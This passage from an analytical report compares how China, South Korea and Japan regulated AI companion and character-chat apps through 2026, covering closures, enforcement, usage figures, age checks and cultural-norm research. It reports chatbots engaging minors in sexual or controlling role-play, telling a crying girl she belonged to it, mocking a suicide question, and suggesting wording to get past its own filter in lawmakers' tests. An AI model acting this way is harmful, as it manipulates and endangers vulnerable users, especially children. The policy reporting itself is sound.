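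Providers have to guess what counts as inducing addiction and when a user's distress requires intervention. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the lack of measurable thresholds for both was the greatest difficulty.

### Why the big chatbots closed their agents

The largest companies began closing their agents before a standard was in place. Tencent removed Yuanbao's agents on 30 June 2026. On 3 July, ByteDance announced that Doubao's agents would close on 15 July and that users' data would be available until 15 October. Alibaba closed Qwen's agents on 15 July. Smaller services also shut down, including NetEase's companion app Miaoshi.

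The companies removed both AI partners and agents that only look up information or write documents, though the Measures did not require them to. Adults in China may still have an AI partner, and the rules do not cover the other agents.

Zhang Linghan thinks the platforms feared that agents sold as tools would gradually turn into companions. Users had created so many agents that the platforms could not check each one, so closing the whole feature was safer. Another commentator, Tian Feng, pointed to the safety assessment, which has a threshold of 100,000 monthly users. Doubao had 382 million by June, and each user-made agent could put Doubao's operator in breach. According to Tian, Shanghai's regulator had already removed 14,000 unlawful agents.

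Wang Zhiyuan considers regulation only the trigger for the closure. He argues that companions used a lot of computing power and brought in little revenue, so the large platforms had no reason to pay for compliance. He also writes that Doubao's activity and user retention hardly suffered, but he published this nine days before the closure, too early to measure its full effect. The three explanations are compatible. If the feature had been profitable, it would have been worth checking each agent, and without the legal risk, even an unprofitable feature could have stayed online.

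ByteDance continued to offer companions by directing Doubao's users to Maoxiang, which relies on characters that the company runs itself and can review more easily. Operators of other apps reported an influx of users and began to check identities. Companies were also moving into hardware. Legal Daily's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) describes a life-size companion robot that attracted more than 13,000 orders before its launch event in late June ended. One legal scholar interviewed for the article said advertisements should not promise to "cure loneliness" or replace the love of a family.

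### How users said goodbye

Many users felt bereaved by the closures. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, said it was as if their parents had forced them to separate. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that others deleted the apps in protest, tried to recreate their partners elsewhere from old chats, or urged people to call the authorities.

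One woman's boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice in an agent and entered his personality, his family history and their shared memories. Four days after she finished, she received the closure notice. She told China Newsweek that she felt she had lost him again.

A user whom Sixth Tone calls Chen had built an agent from her ex-boyfriend's details and recordings of his voice, and had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said the chats became an addiction that made her cling to the past, which is the kind of harm the Measures are meant to prevent. But when the service closed and the agent disappeared, she grieved, then paid to build another on a different platform.

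The episode resembles the removal of erotic role-play from Replika in 2023, except that Chinese law now required notice. Article 20 requires providers to tell users in advance if they intend to end a service, but it sets no minimum notice period. ByteDance gave Doubao's users twelve days. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, argues that platforms should also help people save memories, move their characters and mourn. Doubao's three-month transfer period partly did this, but Doubao's servers were not connected to Maoxiang's, and some users doubted that their companions would be the same after the move.

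These accounts are weak evidence of how most users felt. Reporters sought out people who were grieving, and users who had made an agent once and forgotten it had no reason to post about the closure.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Officials began to act before the Measures took effect. In May, after the reports in Southern Metropolis Daily, a district regulator in Hangzhou told the companion app EchoMe to leave the app stores and correct its faults. It had not returned by 21 July. MoMood, a similar app, also suspended its service in May. By mid-July it limited under-18s to agents for English practice or emotional guidance, and required them to enter a guardian's details first.

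Zhumengdao promised better age checks and limits on minors' hours and spending. In the same notice, described in Southern Metropolis Daily's *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), it promised to remove "bad subcultures", a vague category that could include material unrelated to dependence or children.

On 20 July the CAC publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online, whose targets included AI characters with vulgar or suggestive output. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) found that one app, whose name means roughly "Meow Little Phone", had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, on the day the Measures took effect. A second campaign, against AI misuse in general, entered a new phase around the end of August. Its targets, listed in People's Daily Online's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), include harm to minors but not companions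 specifically.

Children could still get around the ban. In August the news outlet 羊城派, in *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), described a middle-school pupil with four accounts on a companion app. On her three adult accounts, the app mostly recommended romantic stories and set no time limit. On the fourth, a minor's account, it offered friendship. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that an identity check at registration does not establish who is using the phone.

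Apple took the most drastic action against a Chinese company's companion app. 雷科技's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026) reports that Apple removed MiniMax's Talkie from its app store worldwide because of sexual content, a day after journalists from Britain and Australia submitted evidence. The journalists had found children in humiliating, controlling and sexual role-play. In one case, a character called a 12-year-old girl worthless at her request. When she said she was crying, it apologised and told her she belonged to it.

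The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they probably do not protect foreign children who use Talkie. Chinese officials may punish MiniMax for offering a virtual boyfriend to a girl in Shanghai, but a girl in London has to rely on British law and Apple for protection.

No fine under Article 30 appears to have become public by early December. The largest companies withdrew their agents before anyone could fine them, so the lack of known fines doesn't show that the Measures have had little effect.

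### Dependence and loneliness

Official explanations focus on dependence, privacy and safety. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote a commentary to accompany the draft. Geopolitechs summarises his three aims as protecting human dignity, preventing addiction and protecting life. The incidents he cited were all foreign, and included the lawsuits against Character.AI and Italy's action against Replika. He also quoted the State Council's support for companion AI and its hope for a "warmer" intelligent society.

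The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Over 60 per cent had used AI, and more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. If both figures refer to everyone surveyed, about a third of the children who had used AI wanted to chat only with AI.

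But the survey does not show that AI caused the preference. Nobody asked the same children before they started using AI, and a bullied child may prefer software because of how other children behave. The statement could also describe either a passing mood or a lasting withdrawal.

Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) cites stronger evidence from Finland, a two-year study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users. The study found that companions can ease loneliness but that long-term use is linked to more anxiety and depression. Here too, growing anxiety may have led people to use chatbots for longer. If both findings are correct, a rule that reduces long-term use could protect some people's mental health and make others lonelier.

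Critics say the rules do nothing about the reasons people turn to companions. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek social comfort. She quotes a woman who said other people called her melodramatic and only AI listened. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, said AI had helped when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age.

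The criticism is fair in that the Measures do not require anyone to provide counselling or human company. It is less fair as a reason to oppose them, because rules about software can stop an app from exploiting a newcomer to Chengdu who has no friends there, even if they cannot find her any. The more serious problem is that companies responded by taking away a source of comfort from adults whom the law allowed to keep it.

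In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, the legal scholar Cui Jingzi (2026) proposes giving users separate controls for the functions that strengthen attachment, so they could reduce or switch off a companion's affectionate manner without losing the companion. Cui would also require clear warnings that a chatbot offering psychological help has no professional qualifications.

### Popular norms and state priorities

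The rules on minors probably have wide support. Sexualised characters and ineffective youth modes had drawn public attention before July, and several local consumer associations had called for better regulation. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international surveys, most people wanted to discourage children from becoming attached to AI. However, this evidence doesn't show what Chinese parents think about a 17-year-old having a virtual boyfriend.

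There is less reason to think that the rules for adults express a popular norm. Chinese participants in the study by Folk and colleagues approved of an imagined friendship with a chatbot almost as much as one with a person. The study does not contradict the Measures, because someone who approves of such a friendship may also welcome a reminder after two hours. But it gives no sign of a general disapproval that lawmakers were expressing.

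The state's priorities are clearest in the rules on content. Article 8 begins with national security, subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects. Emotional dependence comes fifth. A companion that criticised the Party would break the rules even without proof that it had harmed the user.

Many Chinese people suspect that the government also wants more births. Song said that any app that kept women too busy to have children would get banned. The suspicion is understandable because the population is shrinking, but there is little evidence for it. The Measures do not mention marriage or births, and they let adults have AI partners, which a policy to raise births would probably ban first. They do protect "real" relationships in general, which could serve family policy as well as users' wellbeing.

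A desire for stability may better explain the rules. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, describes a Chinese tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems, and cites the suicides of young Americans as an example of what officials wanted to avoid. This would explain why China acted before it had a comparable case of its own.

These priorities can conflict in the treatment of the elderly. Article 10 forbids providers from aiming to replace social contact, while Article 6 encourages AI companionship for old people. Beijing Review opens its article on the rules with Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who talks to a smart speaker every day. She says it never gets impatient with her, and that her children have their own lives and can't always be there.

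## Character chat in Korea and AI partners in Japan, 2024 to 2026

Unlike China, South Korea still had no law specifically for emotional AI at the end of November 2026. That autumn, lawmakers, a content regulator and Apple pressured the country's leading companion apps, mostly over teenagers, and the companies responded by setting their own limits.

### How Zeta and Crack work

Both apps offer character chat, in which users talk or role-play with invented AI characters. Zeta belongs to Scatter Lab, the company behind Lee Luda, and uses conversation data the company has collected since Luda's time, according to *외로움 달래는 AI에 지갑 열었다…'감성 AI' 돌풍* (이, 2026). Luda was one character, a student with a fixed personality, whereas Zeta has more than 2.5 million, according to Scatter Lab's App Store description, *zeta*. They include a two-faced student council president and a chief executive who offers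 a love affair under contract. Users can also create a character by choosing its name, personality and interests.

Chatting on Zeta is free for any length of time, and the app earns money from extras such as an illustration of the current scene. A 30-year-old woman told 이 that she had meant to try the app briefly but used it for an hour and a half. She said the story moved along even when she put little effort into her replies. People often stop talking because they run out of things to say, and an app that always continues the plot removes that reason to stop.

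Wrtn Technologies runs Crack, where each character comes with a personality, a fictional world and a relationship to the user. ZDNet Korea's *친구처럼 다가온 'AI 캐릭터챗'* (2026) reports that 257,635 teenagers used Crack in August 2026, or 47.8 per cent of its monthly users.

Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, describes Zeta as entertainment in which the user becomes the hero of a story. That is probably accurate for many users, such as a girl who plays through twenty melodramas in a month much as she would read web novels. But a girl who returns to the same character every night for comfort is using Zeta as a companion, and figures for total use do not distinguish between the two.

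### Where the 110 million hours came from

At a parliamentary audit on 12 October 2026, the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee said that people spent 110 million hours a month on Zeta, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten Zeta users were in their teens or twenties (안 and 서, 2026, *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"*). 최 and 장 (2026), in *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보*, attribute the same figures to data that another lawmaker, Kim Woo-young, released at the audit.

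Neither article names the month or the firm that measured usage, but the numbers match a report from June that gave Zeta 113.41 million hours of use in February 2026 and ChatGPT 50.47 million. The firm was probably Wiseapp Retail, which tracks app use in South Korea. *Gen Z picks Zeta* gives Wiseapp's figures for October, apparently of 2025, as 73.62 million hours for Zeta, 48.28 million for ChatGPT and 8.98 million for Crack. A competing tracker, Mobile Index, put ChatGPT's app at about 23.83 million hours in October 2025, so ChatGPT's February figure fits Wiseapp's series much better.

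The lawmakers were therefore apparently quoting figures that were eight months old, and ChatGPT had grown quickly since. By October 2026 Mobile Index counted 50.98 million hours on its app, according to 최 (2026), in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*. That count leaves out ChatGPT's website, which many people presumably use at work. Zeta may still have been ahead in October, but it was no longer safe to say that people spent twice as much time on it as on ChatGPT.

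The number of users is even less certain. 이 reports more than 4.02 million monthly users in South Korea in February, while Mobile Index puts the average for the first half of the year at 1.29 million. Dividing the February hours by the number of users and by 28 days gives very different pictures of a typical user:

| Monthly users | Average time per user |
|---|---|
| 4.02 million | 1.0 hour a day |
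| 1.29 million | 3.1 hours a day |

The second row mixes figures from two trackers and is probably too high. Scatter Lab advertises average use of more than two hours, presumably per day. Financial News' *My Favorite Is AI* (2026) reports that in August, people spent up to six times as long on some relationship apps as on ChatGPT. All these figures suggest heavy use, but an average of one hour a day would call for quite different policies than an average of three.

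### What lawmakers found in the youth mode

Zeta's default "safe mode" is supposed to exclude material harmful to young people, and its freer mode is open only to users who have proved they are adults. Two lawmakers' offices tested the safe mode before the audit.

Hwang Jung-a's office tested Zeta using a scenario with an underage character and obtained dialogue depicting sexual violence, exploitation and blackmail. 최 and 장 report that the filter blocked about 200 utterances during the test, but some inappropriate replies got through after repeated attempts to evade it. The chatbot itself sometimes suggested wording that would pass the filter.

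When Kim Sun-min's office asked a character whether the user should die, the character mocked the question as a familiar trick, and the conversation went on to scenes of death and mourning (안 and 서, 2026, *AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*). Scatter Lab says Zeta refers users to a counselling service when it repeatedly detects mentions of suicide or self-harm. A teenager who seriously asks the question once might therefore get the character's answer but no referral.

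The tests show that the safe mode can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users, since at least the first test involved deliberate attempts to get round the filter. The second is more worrying because a distressed teenager could easily type the same question.

Lee relied on a survey of 3,300 people aged 14 and over by the children's charity Green Umbrella. She said 52 per cent of those who had asked a chatbot about subjects such as self-harm, violence or sex received specific answers. ZDNet Korea reports only that they received an answer. That could include replies explaining how to reach a crisis line, so the figure is weak evidence of harm.

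Complaints had not brought quick action either. Of 119 complaints about character chat, 76 were still under review, and at least one had waited 494 days. Kim Jong-cheol, the chair of the Korea media commission, admitted there were blind spots in the protection of children.

### Three hours a day

On the day of the audit, Scatter Lab announced that by the end of 2026 it plans to limit young users by default to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won (about $66) of spending a month. Zeta will suggest a break as the time runs out and then stop the chat. ZDNet Korea's *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* (2026) reports that Wrtn had announced the same limits in September, to start in early 2027. Young users of Crack may exceed the limits if a guardian completes an identity check and agrees. The change will lower Crack's monthly spending cap for teenagers from 500,000 won to 100,000 won.

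The three-hour daily limit is generous. It allows a teenager 90 hours of chat in a 30-day month, or 180 across both apps. California's default limit from July 2027 will be two hours a day and one hour at a time. The Korean limit will affect only the heaviest users if the average Zeta user chats for an hour a day. If the average is nearer three hours, and teenagers use the app about as much as adults do, it will interrupt a large share of teenagers.

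When Green Umbrella asked young people which safeguard they wanted, only 6.2 per cent chose time limits. A larger share, 39.7 per cent, chose restrictions on entering personal information, while 28.9 per cent chose blocking dangerous questions and answers and 11.8 per cent chose an automatic connection to counsellors in a crisis. Heavy users may dislike limits on themselves, but the second most popular choice, blocking dangerous questions and answers, matches the failures that lawmakers found. Kim Na-jeong of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, similarly argues that the risk comes from a chatbot's design and that a single conversation can be dangerous.

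An earlier curfew on online games gives the South Korean government a reason to avoid time limits on AI use. From 2011 until the start of 2022, the curfew barred children under 16 from playing between midnight and 6 am. Kim Na-jeong told a seminar at Seoul National University on 25 November that children got round it by borrowing their parents' identities or moving to foreign services. Kim Hye-suk, the media commission official responsible for protecting AI users, said there that the government had learned a great deal from the law and was unlikely to restrict AI use so drastically. ZDNet Korea's *아동·청소년 AI 과의존 우려* (2026) reports both speeches.

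China modelled its rules for AI companions on its video game restrictions. South Korean officials had tried a similar restriction on games and saw that experience as a warning. The two neighbours both have large gaming industries and anxious parents, yet they reached opposite conclusions, which we would not expect if they shared an East Asian attitude to children and technology.

### What existing Korean law covers

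South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI and to label what the AI produces. It adds duties for "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, but does not list companionship among them. Zeta already displays a notice on the chat screen that the character is an AI, so the duty to inform users probably changes little for its users.

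At the Seoul seminar, Kang Young-eun, a lawyer for Green Umbrella, called for the AI Basic Act to recognise "deployers" of AI and give them at least basic duties of transparency and labelling. She also wanted companies to disclose how their products encourage addiction. Kim Jong-cheol had told Lee at the October audit that the government would work on protecting children by amending the network law or supplementing the Act.

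Korea's older laws are poorly suited to character chat. The network law and the Youth Protection Act restrict access to posts and other published material, but a chatbot writes new text for one person in a private conversation. The laws also set different age limits, with privacy law giving special protection to children under 14 and the Youth Protection Act covering people under 19. The National Assembly Research Service therefore sees a gap for those aged 14 to 18, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 챗봇에 빠진 청소년들* (2026).

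The content regulator, which reviews broadcasts and online material, nevertheless began to apply the youth law. On 21 October it met 15 operators of AI chat services and told them it had found characters with sexually suggestive pictures or profiles, and chatbots that responded to suggestive messages with explicit descriptions. *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의* (박, 2026) reports that the regulator demanded that operators screen both users' messages and the AI's replies, separate adult content from the rest, label it as harmful to young people, and keep checking whether children could bypass the age check. The operators agreed that children needed protection but said that start-ups had few staff for such work.

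By 17 November the regulator had sent Scatter Lab, Wrtn and other operators advance notice that it was considering classifying material on their services as harmful to youth. It was still collecting their replies and had not yet decided (이, 2026, *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*). Such a classification suits comics and films, whose content stays the same after review. A reviewer can also check a character's picture and opening scene, but not the thousands of conversations people will later have with the character.

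On the same day, Scatter Lab announced a new safety team that would report directly to the chief executive. It said it would assign half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations. The company plans to give each storyline an age rating and review it when a creator writes it, when it is released and when the app displays it. It also plans to check conversations with a separate model, which makes sense because a harmless storyline can turn into a harmful exchange. No results were available yet.

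### A law for "relational AI"

Kwon Eun-jeong, a professor at Gachon University, proposed a special law at a forum that Lee Ju-hee hosted in Seoul on 30 November. The law would sort AI services into types, including generative AI, conversational AI, relational AI and agents, and set duties according to their risks and functions. It would restrict relational AI designs that cause emotional dependence or excessive use, and require providers of relational AI to connect users in crisis with professional counsellors. ZDNet Korea's *이주희 의원 "AI 정서적 의존·에이전트 위험, 실효성 있는 보호 체계 마련할 것"* (2026) covers the forum.

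Kwon argued that the danger had moved from content to the design of the service. Officials can find and delete an illegal post, but dependence builds up in private exchanges that nobody outside sees. She thought amending existing laws one at a time would not solve this. She proposed that the state write principles and minimum protections into law, that companies and users agree on detailed codes of conduct, and that the state step in if self-regulation failed.

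The category resembles China's "human-like interaction services". In China, however, regulators issue the rules and a national committee drafts the technical standard, while under Kwon's plan the industry and its users would do much of that work. That could produce more practical rules, but companies that profit from long conversations would help set the limits on their length.

Other speakers wanted to extend the proposal. Kim Hwi-hong of the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body, said that the same duties should apply to general chatbots that offer continuing emotional exchange. He preferred to limit time on the features most likely to cause excessive use rather than on a whole service. The lawyer Kim Ha-na pointed out that companies hold the design documents and records that an injured user needs to prove fault. She proposed requiring companies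 to keep records of interactions, giving users a right to see them, and lightening or even reversing the burden of proof for victims of high-risk services. These measures could have helped a plaintiff like Megan Garcia in Florida, although stored conversations about sex, grief or suicidal thoughts would be dangerous if they leaked.

Industry representatives warned of overlapping laws and asked how a model's developer and the company offering the service would share responsibility. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association argued that more legal duties do not necessarily produce better protection. The failure of the gaming curfew gives her argument some support.

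### Age checks and everyone's privacy

Kwon's plan was only a proposal at a forum, but a parliamentary committee had already taken up a separate package of measures on children's use of AI on 8 September. The package included age and identity checks, guardian consent, time limits and a response to self-harm and suicide risks.

Oh Byoung-il, who heads the Digital Justice Network, objected at the November forum that age checks meant to protect teenagers could violate the privacy of all users. To find out who is under 19, a service has to check everyone, including adults who want to keep an AI partner secret. Scatter Lab's own history offers a precedent for this concern, as South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021 for misusing private messages to build Luda.

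The media commission is considering a partial solution in which an existing identity service would tell the chat company only whether a user is an adult or a minor, without passing on a name or date of birth. The identity service would still know who the user is and might be able to see which app requested the check, so users would have to trust another company. Asking users to state their own age protects privacy better, but it keeps out only the children who answer truthfully.

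Oh also asked whether the law should protect only the young, since addictive design can affect adults. A survey that Kang cited gives this concern some support, as 37.2 per cent of adults described themselves as dependent on AI, compared with 51.7 per cent of young people. But the question covered AI in general, so it does not measure emotional dependence. An office worker who cannot write a report without AI could also answer yes. Protecting adults through design rules would at least not require knowing anyone's age. For example, a ban on messages that beg users to come back could apply to every account.

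### Apple's adult rating

In early November 2026, before South Korean officials had decided anything, Apple announced that it would ask developers in its age-rating questionnaire whether their apps let a virtual companion exchange romantic or sexual content with the user. Apps that allow this must be rated at least 18+. The question appeared on 16 November, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to answer it.

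Zeta had already disappeared from Apple's store. Scatter Lab announced on 7 November that new users could no longer download the iPhone app. Existing users could keep using and paying for it, but new users had to use the website. ZDNet Korea's *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (2026) also reports, citing data published by the role-play company RolePlaya, that the foreign apps PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai disappeared from the store in several countries during October.

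The new rating is unlikely to be the direct cause, because Zeta disappeared nine days before the rating took effect and the three foreign apps went earlier still. Apple tightened its rules on AI-made sexual images of real people on 16 October, but PolyBuzz was reportedly gone by 15 October. Scatter Lab believes the block relates to standards for protecting users in foreign markets, but says Apple has given it no specific reason. Crack stayed available, so Apple had not removed every Korean character-chat app.

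The effect on Crack is much clearer. Wrtn plans to raise the app's age rating on Apple devices from 15+ to 18+, and has already given an adult rating to Kyarapu, its character-chat service in Japan. 이 notes that Wrtn did this to meet Apple's requirements and that it is unrelated to the Korean regulator's proceedings. Wrtn changed the terms on which it offers romance to Japanese teenagers because of Apple's questionnaire, without a decision by the Korean or Japanese government.

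The rule also fits poorly with the Korean companies' plans. Wrtn's three-hour limit is based on teenagers being allowed to use Crack, but the new rating classifies the app as unsuitable for them. Nearly half of Crack's users in August were teenagers. They may still be able to reach it on other devices or through a browser, where Apple's rating does not apply, so Wrtn still needs its own age checks and filters.

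Developers who want iPhone users have to follow Apple's 18+ rule, even if parents in Seoul and Osaka never agreed that romance with an AI should start at 18. The rule is a company's condition of sale rather than a shared expectation, but the 18+ label may in time shape what parents regard as normal. Apple can impose the rule because it controls the App Store, which also allowed it to remove the Chinese company MiniMax's Talkie worldwide.

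Apple's dividing line is also narrower than those in the laws. Under its question, a virtual boyfriend who sends one good-night message a week needs an adult rating, but a virtual best friend who begs a lonely 13-year-old not to log off does not, although the friend is more likely to make the child dependent. New York's law for minors covers both. Apple's question is easier to answer because a developer knows whether its characters flirt but may not know which users depend on them.

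### Apps and robots in Japan

Japan has become an important market for Korean character chat. Zeta's revenue there was 691 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and average revenue per user passed $10. Without the starting figure, the growth rate is little guide to how many Japanese people use Zeta, but the revenue per user suggests that a good number are willing to pay even though basic chat is free.

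The success probably owes much to the stories, and the animism thesis is not needed to explain the sales. Character chat uses stock characters from web novels and anime. Zeta's description includes "yandere and tsundere relationships", Japanese terms for a dangerously obsessive lover and a cold one who gradually softens. Japanese users had already become attached to Rinna, a local character.

Japanese companies also sell companions that do not rely on conversation. Sony brought back its robot dog in 2018 under the name aibo, and in 2019 the Tokyo company Groove X began selling Lovot, a warm, furry robot on wheels that seeks its owner's attention and makes sounds instead of speaking. Apple's rating question hardly applies to these robots. An owner can become as attached to a Lovot as to a virtual partner, but it produces no romantic or sexual text for regulators to examine.

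Surveys do not suggest that these products reflect general enthusiasm for AI companions. In YouGov's 2026 poll, Japanese expectations of AI companions were only slightly higher than American ones and far below Indonesian ones. Zeta's paying customers may be a devoted minority, as AIBO's most attached owners were.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, regulates AI much more lightly than the Chinese measures or South Korea's AI Basic Act. It creates a national headquarters for AI strategy, supports research and use, and expects companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act contains no fines, even for a provider whose virtual partner has made a customer dependent. Other Japanese laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, still apply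 to companion apps.

### Whether Korea and Japan share a position

The same Korean companies offer some of the same products in Korea and Japan, with similar kinds of character, and Apple's rule applies in both countries. But Zeta's popularity in Japan is evidence of what some people buy, and only weak evidence of what most people in either country find acceptable.

South Korea's general AI law provides for fines, while Japan's relies on cooperation. In South Korea, the content regulator has also opened proceedings against character-chat services, and lawmakers are pressing for age checks and limits on use. The country may be moving towards rules on dependence like China's, but its officials have rejected drastic limits on use, and the detailed proposals leave more to industry than China's rules do.

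The foreign examples in the Korean debate came mostly from outside East Asia. The National Assembly Research Service cited the American lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, California's SB 243, the EU's AI Act and British plans to set a minimum age of 18 for romantic chatbots. Kang discussed American state laws in detail. ZDNet Korea compared South Korea with Australia, whose draft law, published in September 2026, would make digital services responsible for protecting users under 18, with fines of up to A$109.2 million. If South Korea adopts a law on relational AI, any resemblance to California's or Australia's may therefore come from borrowing, and a resemblance to China's would be weak evidence of a common culture.

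Public opinion doesn't set South Korea and Japan apart from the West as a group either. In the experiment with GPT-4o, people in both countries rated the chatbot about as humanlike as Germans and Americans did. Japanese participants were less favourable than Chinese ones towards an imagined friendship with a chatbot, and no comparable study has tested Koreans. The available evidence does not support the idea that South Korea and Japan share one "East Asian" position, and including China would make that idea even less accurate.

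## Whether a model's emotional behaviour can be fitted to a culture

To build one companion for Korean users and another for Japanese users, a developer would have to know how emotional norms differ between the two countries, and then get a model to follow them. Psychologists have studied cultural differences in emotional norms for decades, mostly by comparing Americans with East Asians. Tests of whether language models can follow such norms are much newer, and the results are mostly discouraging.

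### Which emotions people want to feel

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the emotions people feel from those they would like to feel. In 2006 she and two colleagues proposed that culture shapes the ideal emotions more than the actual ones. They expected Americans, who see themselves as more independent, to value excitement because it helps people act, and East Asians, who see themselves as more interdependent, to value calm because it leaves people free to attend to their surroundings. If they are right, a companion that greets every user excitedly would suit Americans better than Japanese people.

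In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 124 datasets with about 31,000 participants, collected between 2002 and 2023. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they felt, and would like to feel, states such as "excited", "calm" and "dull". Because people in some cultures tend to choose the middle of a scale, the researchers standardised each person's answers before comparing groups.

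| Ideal feelings | European Americans compared with East Asians | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement and similar | Value them more | 0.32 |
| Calm and similar | Value them more | 0.15 |
| Dullness and similar | Reject them more firmly | 0.51 |
| Fear, hostility and similar | Reject them more firmly | 0.22 |
| Positive over negative feelings in general | Stronger preference | 0.48 |

The prediction about excitement held, including in data from other research teams, but European Americans valued calm slightly more than East Asians did, contrary to the prediction. Tsai and colleagues think Americans have changed. European Americans' ratings of calm rose by only 0.009 points a year, or about 0.2 points in two decades, and the difference in trend between cultural groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The early finding may instead have depended on who took part.

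The largest difference concerns unpleasant feelings. Hardly anyone wanted to feel dull, but East Asians minded it less. A companion that hurries to cheer up a sad user may therefore fit American ideals better than East Asian ones. However, the data cover how people want to feel in general, not what they want from someone consoling them.

East Asia is again too varied to treat as one group. South Koreans valued excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese people did, over two and a half times the gap between European Americans and East Asians. The Korean figure comes from fewer than 600 people, so it is less precise than the others. Older people wanted excitement less in all three cultural groups the researchers compared. The slope implies a difference of about 0.3 points between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, roughly as large as the difference between European Americans and East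 Asians.

### Showing feelings and asking for help

Psychologists use the term "display rules" for people's beliefs about which emotions they should show in a given situation. A companion needs such rules to interpret a terse message and to decide how much emotion to express in its replies.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, describe a study in which 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans were more expressive overall and favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans favoured those that set a person apart, such as pride and anger. Psychologists tend to describe both Latin American and East Asian cultures as interdependent, so a developer who assumed that interdependent people are reserved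 would greatly underestimate how expressive Mexicans are.

Another norm governs whether people ask for help openly. In *Culture and Social Support*, Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008) call support "explicit" when people tell others about a problem to get advice, practical help or comfort, and "implicit" when they take comfort from company, or from thinking about those close to them, without disclosing the problem. A man who rings a friend after a bad day at work and talks only about football is using implicit support.

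In the studies reviewed, Asians and Asian Americans used explicit support less than European Americans did. Researchers tested three possible reasons: that friends and family help without being asked, that people feel they should solve their own problems, and that asking might damage relationships. Only the last fully accounted for the difference. Asian Americans worried more about losing face, upsetting the group or attracting criticism.

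An experiment with couples supports the same conclusion. One partner had to prepare a stressful speech while the other did a puzzle, and a hidden camera recorded them. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

The two kinds of support may also affect the body differently. *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (Taylor, Welch and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which students did mental arithmetic and gave a speech. Beforehand, some wrote about a group they felt close to, and others wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support. Asian Americans who wrote about their group reported less stress and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than those who wrote the letter. European Americans showed the reverse. Asian Americans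 who wrote the letter also had higher cortisol than those who did a neutral writing task.

The reluctance to ask for help has appeared in many samples, including Koreans in Korea and Japanese people in Japan, though the same few researchers ran many of the studies. There is less evidence that implicit support works better. Besides the cortisol experiment, the review relies on a diary study in which Korean and European American students reported their most stressful event each day for a week. Koreans were more satisfied with life on days when they had more contact with others, whether or not they talked about the problem. Talking about it helped them too, but was also associated with more regret and shame.

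These findings may not carry over to companions. Kim and colleagues trace the reluctance to fears about human relationships, and a user cannot embarrass software or add to its worries. A woman in Seoul who hides her troubles from her friends may tell an app everything. A companion trained to follow the human norm and never ask about feelings would not give her what she came for. However, the letter-writers found it stressful to compose a request for support even though they never sent it. Researchers could test whether the findings carry over by repeating the experiment with a chatbot as the recipient.

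### What models know about norms

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could predict how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 scenarios, each placing one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations. They compared the predictions with ratings by more than 25,000 people. The scenarios cover everyday conduct rather than emotion as such, but they include flirting and kissing, which many companions simulate.

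To find out whether the models got the size of cultural differences right, the researchers calculated a ratio for each scenario:

compression = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages

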